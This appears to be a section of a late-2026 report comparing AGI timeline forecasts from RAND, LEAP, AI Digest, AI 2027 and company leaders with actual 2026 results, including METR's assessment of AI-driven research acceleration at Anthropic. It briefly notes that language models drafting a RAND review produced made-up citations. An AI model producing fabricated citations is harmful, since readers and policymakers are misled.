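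Other RAND publications of 2026 also do not rely on a forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures meant to prevent disaster whatever course AGI takes. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay reasonably stable. That would hold whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2048.

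This approach works well for cheap measures that are useful in any case, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, but less well for expensive ones. Sarma and colleagues concede that, taken to extremes, the argument from catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that early regulation could favor large companies and discourage useful research. To decide how much to spend, a government needs some estimate of the odds, because a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 calls for a very different budget than a 50% chance. If an institution gives no probability, it leaves that judgment to officials who probably know less about AI than its own researchers do.

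RAND's main review doesn't give a date for AGI, so no one can show that RAND's date is too late. Critics can fairly say, however, that RAND avoids making a forecast that could be tested.

### From fieldwork to policy report

The charge that RAND uses old evidence is easier to check. A small team produced the review. Between October and December 2025, language models wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines and partly from what the models had learned in training. The researchers then checked the text and report correcting made-up citations and outdated facts. They were still checking web pages on March 2, 2026, so the review came out that month at the earliest.

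Other policy publications take longer. For Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, RAND had participants play national security officials facing an AI crisis, in exercises that Sarma and colleagues date to 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable from the previous June. These are the delays between gathering evidence and putting it in front of policymakers:

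| Evidence | Gathered | Policy publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's review of forecasts | By January 2023 | Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | Almost three years |
| Survey of AI researchers | Late 2023 | Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Over two years |
| Metaculus forecast | Late 2024 | Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | About a year |
| RAND's crisis exercises | 2024 | *Infinite Potential*, October 2025 | At least nine months |
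| Roundtable on AI and biology | June 2025 | Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 | Seven months |

The survey shows how the delays add up. AI researchers answered it in late 2023, a journal published the final version in October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues cite it as a 2025 publication, though they note that it was conducted in 2023. The answers cited in RAND's review therefore predate the first models trained to reason at length before responding. Negele and colleagues added a further delay when they reposted their study in May 2026 with the content unchanged.

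Old evidence would make RAND's forecasts too late only if newer evidence pointed to an earlier date, and often it didn't. The Metaculus forecast that Negele and colleagues used gave AGI a 50% chance by 2031. According to AEI, the Metaculus date was March 2030 in February 2025 and had moved to November 2032 by late April. By early 2026 it was 2033. An up-to-date figure would have made the RAND study slightly more cautious. A newer survey would probably have done the same, since LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date in the spring of 2026 than AI researchers had given in 2023, although the two groups answered different questions.

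Elsewhere, old evidence did make RAND researchers more cautious. Negele and colleagues cite the 2050s median from Cotra's 2020 model, although Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues include that revision and a newer calculation that gives about 2030. On economic effects, however, they rely on Danish labor data that end in early 2024 and on METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, which found that the tools slowed developers down, an effect that had probably disappeared within a year.

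The review is also inconsistent about what AI could do. One chapter gives Gemini 3 Deep Think a score of about 85% on the second version of the ARC puzzles as of February 20, 2026. In the next chapter, a table of "current status" still lists leading models as well below expert level on the same puzzles. Someone evidently updated the first passage but not the second. The error is easy to fix, but it shows how quickly a description of current AI can go out of date while a report is in review.

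### Two warning signs, checked in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The review is recent, but AI has advanced enough since then to test for both signs.

By December 2026, nobody had a reliable direct measurement of the first, because two weeks of work is 80 hours and METR doesn't trust its own estimates above 16 hours. Extending the trend gives a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, 43 hours if it doubled every four, and 85 hours if it doubled every three. Only the fastest rate reaches two weeks, and the chance of success on tasks that long would still be only about 50%.

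Finished projects don't show whether AI has met the condition either. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are too short on average, and many aren't software. The Riemann proof is far bigger than any two-week project, but a mathematician guided the AI. Sarma and colleagues don't specify a success rate or how much guidance is allowed, so planners could reasonably disagree about whether AI has met the condition.

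The answer on AI research depends on what you count. If you count code, AI was already doing more than half of the work at Anthropic before RAND published the review. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues cite two statements from Anthropic staff in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models. That December, the creator of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, said Claude had written all of his updates that month.

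AI may have become able to do half of AI research tasks during 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR assumed in his timelines model that AI could do between 25% and 50% of these tasks in January 2026. In his model, going from 37.5%, the middle of that range, to 50% takes about 4.2 times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes ln(4.2) / ln(13) of a year, or not quite seven months, so AI would have reached 50% in August. Starting from 25%, it would take until the spring of 2027. These dates are only as reliable as Kwa's starting guess, and companies don't always hand over the tasks that AI can do.

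If choosing what to study counts as part of research, AI was still doing well under half of the work, judging by its poor results in Kapoor's test of open-ended research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed measures the result of the research, not how much of it AI did.

So the second warning sign had appeared by one measure, probably by another, but not by the one that matters most for SAR. Sarma and colleagues saw part of this problem. Their summary asks for concrete triggers, but a later chapter advises against automatic "trip wires" because AI had already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy had barely changed. They also point out that the best evidence, such as how many experiments AI agents run and what kinds of problems researchers delegate to them, is inside the AI companies. The officials who are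 supposed to respond to the warning sign therefore can't observe it properly yet. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the companies record this evidence in a standard form that they could later share with regulators.

### How other institutions compare

The International AI Safety Report, which experts chosen by some thirty governments help write, also had trouble with publication delay and responded by publishing more often. The first edition came out in January 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, updates were needed in October and November because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report, and a second edition appeared in February 2026. Frequent updates keep the evidence current, but readers can still differ in how cautiously they interpret it. Negele and colleagues cite the 2025 report for the view that AGI may require several fundamental changes in method, which could take a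 long time.

Like RAND, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used scenarios. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes several ways AI could progress by the end of the decade. Stopping at 2030 makes the scenarios easier to check than an open-ended discussion of AGI, but it leaves out the years forecasters disagree about most.

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a much bolder forecast than any in RAND's reports. She said that when officials negotiated the current European budget, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it "already next year". Like many bold forecasts, hers is hard to grade, because she gave no test for approaching human reasoning.

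The Council on Foreign Relations essays drew on nearly the same evidence, most of it only weeks or months old, and still reached different conclusions. The disagreement was one of judgment, and fresher data would not have removed it. Chris McGuire thought the world could be entering an "AI takeoff", and that if the trend held, AI would carry out week-long projects on its own during 2026. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon did reach about a week by that November, though METR can't confirm a figure that high. He also predicted that the debate between hype and skepticism would end in 2026, which it didn't. His colleague Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, thought superintelligence was unlikely to appear, and expected the main story to be adoption. No superintelligence had appeared by December, but "adoption" is a poor description of a year in which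 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

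## Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 against results in 2026

By December 2026, many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 had come due. They came from AI researchers, superforecasters, people with very short timelines and the heads of AI companies, so we can compare these groups' errors over the same period.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error, measured in years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a survey whose earlier rounds gave 2061, 2060 and 2047 for HLMI. Todd reports that in December 2024 the respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem,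 in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the forecast and in the same month that AI Impacts published the survey.

A median forecast of 2054, 30 years away, still leaves some chance of early success. If the researchers thought AI had the same chance of succeeding each year until it did, that median implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or about 4% in total by September 2026. Their actual answers may imply a different figure, but it would have to be several times higher to make the result unsurprising.

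The date of the survey counts in the respondents' favor. That same month, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Anyone who responded before the announcement had good reason to think AI was weak at advanced mathematics.

In 2025, when o3's results were public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists an easier question, in which AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help someone solve it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert probability of 60% by 2040. The median was only 20% by 2030 and 10% by 2027, and superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures reaches 50% in about 2037.

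The experts disagreed widely around these medians. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave a probability of 81% or more by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50%. Some experts were therefore much less surprised than the median suggests, though most of them probably still didn't expect a solution in 2026.

Forecasters with short timelines were not always more accurate. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%, lower than the median expert's estimate. He expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did. He also thought AI might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers.

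### How LEAP's other forecasts came out

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked LEAP's panelists to forecast AI's abilities and its use in the economy. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared the forecasts with the results. For the FrontierMath and programming questions, he gives his own forecasts and notes that most other panelists' were lower, so his figures are upper limits for the typical panelist's forecasts. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming contest problems. Annualized revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

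| Question | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Most panelists below 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Averages for experts, superforecasters and the public all well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| Longest task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Public too low, the others probably too low |
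| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most panelists about 4% | 5.7% | Too low |

The forecasts of benchmark results had the largest errors. AI beat the typical forecasts for both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro a year before they came due. By September 2026 it had nearly reached the 97% on FrontierMath that Todd had forecast for 2030.

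Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He had also been thinking of progress in percentage points. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will expect too little. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

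Panelists made the time-horizon forecasts more recently, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the horizon had to double 1.2 times in 8.4 months, or once every seven months. That is METR's long-run average, but the horizon had been doubling about every four months, which would have taken it to 6.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast about six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

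The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to understand. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 more doublings. If that takes until 2030, each doubling takes two and a half to three years, compared with the seven months the same panel expected during 2026. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have expected shortages of computing power or training data. But such a sharp slowdown needs an explanation, and METR had seen no sign of a slowdown in its results.

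Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than AI experts did, while the public expected this by 2037. This is an exception to Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Superforecasters may have learned from earlier errors, or they may do better when they can extend METR's trend than when they have to imagine how hard a test is.

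The forecast for AI use at work missed by less, and Todd's own range included the result. The typical panelist had expected almost no growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, about four times the share when the forecast was made, which implies that AI was already assisting with 4% or 5%. Reaching 18% by the end of 2030 from 5.7% at the end of 2025 would require growth of 26% a year, so it is too soon to call the 2030 forecast cautious.

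Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on the overall economy by late 2026. The errors in the table are related, because better reasoning in AI models raises several of these measures at once.

### LEAP's disputed scenario question

LEAP's most widely quoted result about the speed of progress can't be scored until 2030, and critics have objected to how the institute presented it. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and independently develops cancer treatments. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

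The panelists were asked which of the three scenarios would best match reality, not for those probabilities, and they had no option slower than the slow scenario. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, "slow" would be the best match, so the 28% covers every disappointing outcome, including ones with far less progress than the scenario describes. One critic thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI, since AI in it can do much of the work of research assistants, software engineers and novelists. Others read the description as AI that helps with some of the tasks in those jobs.

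Panelists also had to estimate what share of a future panel would choose each scenario. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. She should answer 23% for rapid progress, even though she gives it no chance. Another panelist could give the same answer because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid. The average of such answers therefore doesn't measure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

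A defender of the survey argued that experts would have put far more than 28% on the slow scenario if they had found it wildly ambitious. The critic replied that no one can tell from the answers whether the wording influenced them, because a defender could have explained away a high figure just as easily. The critic is right, and only a test with different wording would show whether it had an effect. The institute accepted that its summary had left out the "best matching" condition and promised to revise the report.

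Correcting the mistake makes the experts look more cautious, if anything, because some of those who chose "slow" may have expected even less progress than that option described. The problem doesn't affect the benchmark and revenue forecasts, which had ordinary numerical answers.

### The survey that was nearly right about 2025

The best evidence against a general bias toward caution comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

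| Question | Known score | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
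| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Epoch AI treats Cybench as the only clear miss among the benchmarks. It originally put the OSWorld result at 66.3%, but the corrected figure is 12.6 points above the forecast, so OSWorld was a fairly clear miss too. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and other models might have scored higher. Even so, two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, which is much better than LEAP's record.

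Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend when forecasting Cybench scores. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because strong hacking ability might bring them more scrutiny. Respondents expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to climb quickly to around 90% because companies were working hard on that benchmark, but their forecast was seven points too high.

AI Digest had recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the conference researchers did. Respondents with later dates were about as accurate as those with earlier ones, so short timelines don't explain the group's accuracy. The respondents had probably all been following AI closely.

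AI Digest's respondents did better than LEAP's panelists, but their shorter forecasting period can't explain the difference on FrontierMath. They expected AI to score 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, with newer information, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026, even though AI would have an extra year to improve. Who was forecasting, and which earlier scores they had in mind, must have mattered more than the length of the period.

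AI Digest's respondents also had the easier year to forecast. One way to extend a benchmark trend is to assume that the odds, the share of problems AI solves divided by the share it fails, keep growing at the same rate. The odds on FrontierMath rose 2.2-fold as the score went from o3's 24% to 40.7% a year later. The same growth in 2026 would have brought the score to 60% by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September. A forecaster who was exactly right about 2025 could therefore have been badly wrong about 2026. Starting from the 2% record before o3 would have given her 96%, but the correct starting point was obvious only afterward.

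The respondents' record on questions about the real world was mixed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Respondents were too cautious in doubting that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

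The respondents' biggest miss was revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue of $4.7 billion as the starting figure instead of the year-end figure of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

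Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The stable job market and low public concern fit this, but revenue doesn't, because companies and consumers were paying for AI much sooner than even this unusually optimistic group had predicted. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, though it is an imperfect measure of usefulness because customers can pay for tools that don't help them.

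### AI 2027 against events

The revenue figures in *AI 2027*, the most detailed fast forecast from the period, were also too low. In the scenario, the leading AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion that month, 1.7 times as much.

Overall progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Early in 2026, its authors estimated the pace at 65% of the scenario's, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90%. At 70 to 90%, the world would be about two to five months behind the scenario in August 2026, sixteen months after publication, which is a small error for such a detailed forecast.

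A scenario can run slightly ahead of events even if its forecasters were too cautious, because their medians can be later than the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. If the pace holds, the scenario will have been a little early and Lifland's median at least two years late. Anyone who calls *AI 2027* too optimistic or too conservative should therefore specify whether they mean the scenario or the forecasters' medians.

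The forecasters are also grading their own forecast. Outsiders can easily check revenue, but to combine many kinds of progress into a single percentage, the forecasters must decide which events in the scenario matter and how much. They have at least published unflattering results, including the 65% figure.

In their latest comparison, from November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. This five-month lead is much less certain than the revenue figures because the calculation relied on METR's very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up and its guess that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the increase. The world can also be ahead of the scenario on this measure but behind on others, since a recent acceleration takes time to make up for slower progress earlier.

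### The record of company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made much bolder claims than most forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the great majority of its forecasts fall far short of the company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd nevertheless concludes that the company heads were only a little too optimistic. His rule is that something they said would happen in six months would take six to 18.

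The strongest case for the leaders is a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had already left the company. In July 2025 he predicted AI's advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who got it right.

Other prominent claims did worse. Here are three that came due in 2025, along with the latest date at which each could come true under Todd's rule, which allows up to three times the stated period:

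| Claim | Original deadline | Latest date under Todd's rule | State of the claim in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | April 2029 | Missed the deadline and still untrue |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | Disputed, since companies use agents but seldom as substitutes for employees |
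| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | About right at AI companies, wrong for programmers in general at the deadline |

Musk's forecast is the clearest failure. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes it and points out that AI still makes things up and can't write a prize-winning novel. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus thinks Musk simply moved the date back two years. The new claim leaves out physical work, but it still requires AI to beat people at everything they do on a computer. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction, and Musk didn't respond to either offer.

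Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code is counted. By his own account, Claude was writing most of the code for new Claude models by the deadline, so he was roughly on time for Anthropic. AI's share of all code worldwide was much lower. Unlike an outside forecaster, he could also help make the prediction true at his own company by having its programmers use Claude.

AI Forecast Ledger counts all three claims as misses, and only one of the five predictions it has judged as a success. But it tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and people notice extreme claims more than sensible ones. Only three of the five came from company leaders. The other two were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists and Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which was the one success. The site doesn't name its authors. It checks its verdicts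 with two AI models, including Grok, which Musk's own company makes.

Todd's more favorable verdict has a selection problem too. He chose which claims to discuss and graded them himself. He also had a personal stake, because critics had accused his March 2025 article of repeating company leaders' hype, and the article looks better if the leaders were nearly right. To his credit, he also published his own worst misses. A fair test would include every dated claim the leaders made in some period, even the modest ones, and use grading rules written before the deadlines.

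Many of these forecasts can't be tested because no outcome would contradict them. For example, Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. That is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but people tend to remember the date and forget the qualification, so he may get blame for a prediction he didn't make, or credit for one that could hardly have been wrong.

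Todd's rule is also very lenient, since it gives Musk's 20-month forecast five years to come true. None of the three claims clearly breaks the rule, but only Amodei's has come true within the time it allows, and only at AI companies. "Only a little" too optimistic therefore fairly describes what leaders said about coding and mathematics, where they could see their own unreleased models, but not Musk's claim about general intelligence.

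Musk's forecast is only about a year off so far, but the error grows with every month that passes without AI smarter than any human. If such AI arrives in 2028, he will have been about two years too early. If it arrives in 2050, his error will be almost as large as that of the researchers who forecast 2054 for a famous mathematics problem.

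## How forecasters moved their AGI dates from late 2025 to November 2026

Around the start of 2026, several forecasters known for early AGI dates were moving them later. By November, some of the same people expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. A single outside assessment of Anthropic caused much of the second change.

### The later dates of winter

During 2025, Metaculus users moved their AGI date later, and in December the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates than *AI 2027*. Company leaders still had early targets, but they were less certain about them than their reputation suggests. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an "internal goal" of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, then added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

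The Irish Examiner reported in January that Daniel Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, with autonomous coding likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Other reports gave his date as 2030, which was his median for the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The 2034 date for superintelligence was probably Eli Lifland's. It evidently came from the AI Futures Project's website, which showed results with Lifland's settings by default until after the articles appeared. The project complained that several newspapers had presented those results as Kokotajlo's view.

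The apparent delay from 2027 to 2034 comes from comparing the scenario's date for automated coding with a date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The mean was 75% if every prediction, rather than every category, was given equal weight. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in staff and computing power to delay it further. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

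### Why the dates moved earlier in April

On April 2, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought their median dates for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's expanded set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

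A simplified calculation gives the approximate effect of each of the last two changes. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon was 10.4 doublings away and a three-year horizon was 12. Twelve doublings at 5.5 months each take 66 months, while 10.4 doublings at four months each take 42. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 months of the 24-month difference, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's date moved by less than 24 months, partly because his model already included doublings that sped up over time.

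Between a quarter and a third of the change in this calculation comes from Kokotajlo's judgment that Opus 4.6 was impressive. The faster doubling is better supported, but some of it comes from METR's new choice of tasks.

The group also cited evidence outside METR's tests. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the group respected kept predicting earlier dates for the automation of AI research than the group's own, though it gave their predictions little weight. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, said the faster trend suggested a median of about three years to AGI, even though it predicted that the trend would slow.

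### LEAP's eighth survey

LEAP's panelists answered their AGI question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The question's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a harder test, which requires AI to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A panelist using the footnote's test could reasonably give a later date.

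The median AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying that 25% by the experts' 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 without that assumption. In the year these forecasts were made, the AI Futures Project was discussing 2028. The summary gives no AGI date for the public.

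The institute gives no earlier answer to this question, so the survey can't show whether the panel's AGI date had moved since 2025. The institute did repeat a summer 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

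| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These changes are small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The institute compared the same people's answers, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift, though it might in the surveys of conference researchers. Superforecasters moved the most. The level they most often chose as most likely went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

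On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the median forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to rival agriculture in importance before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI. A few very high answers can also raise an average without affecting the median.

### The summer before the surprise

By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had grown unhappy with time horizons because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they estimated how quickly uplift minus 1 was doubling and extended that trend. For example, if AI makes programmers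 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 0.5. Three doublings bring it to 4, which means programmers are five times as fast.

The forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier but felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

AI already seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Code is only part of research, and AI can easily write twice as many lines as a person would for the same task.

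### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent August 12 to October 29 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its AI.

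Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment on the main question. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

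Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the public part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

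That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmarks' tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the choice between 1.4 and 1.9 has a large effect on later forecasts based on this report.

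Some of the best evidence that the acceleration would last came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that progress in the public models alone could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic built Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. But newer internal models continued the faster trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

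Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. But AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, and staff saw only "signs of life" that it soon might. The assessment therefore describes AI helping people do research faster, which is still some way from SAR.

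Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to make fast progress. Its earlier statements, however, erred toward understating its speed. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

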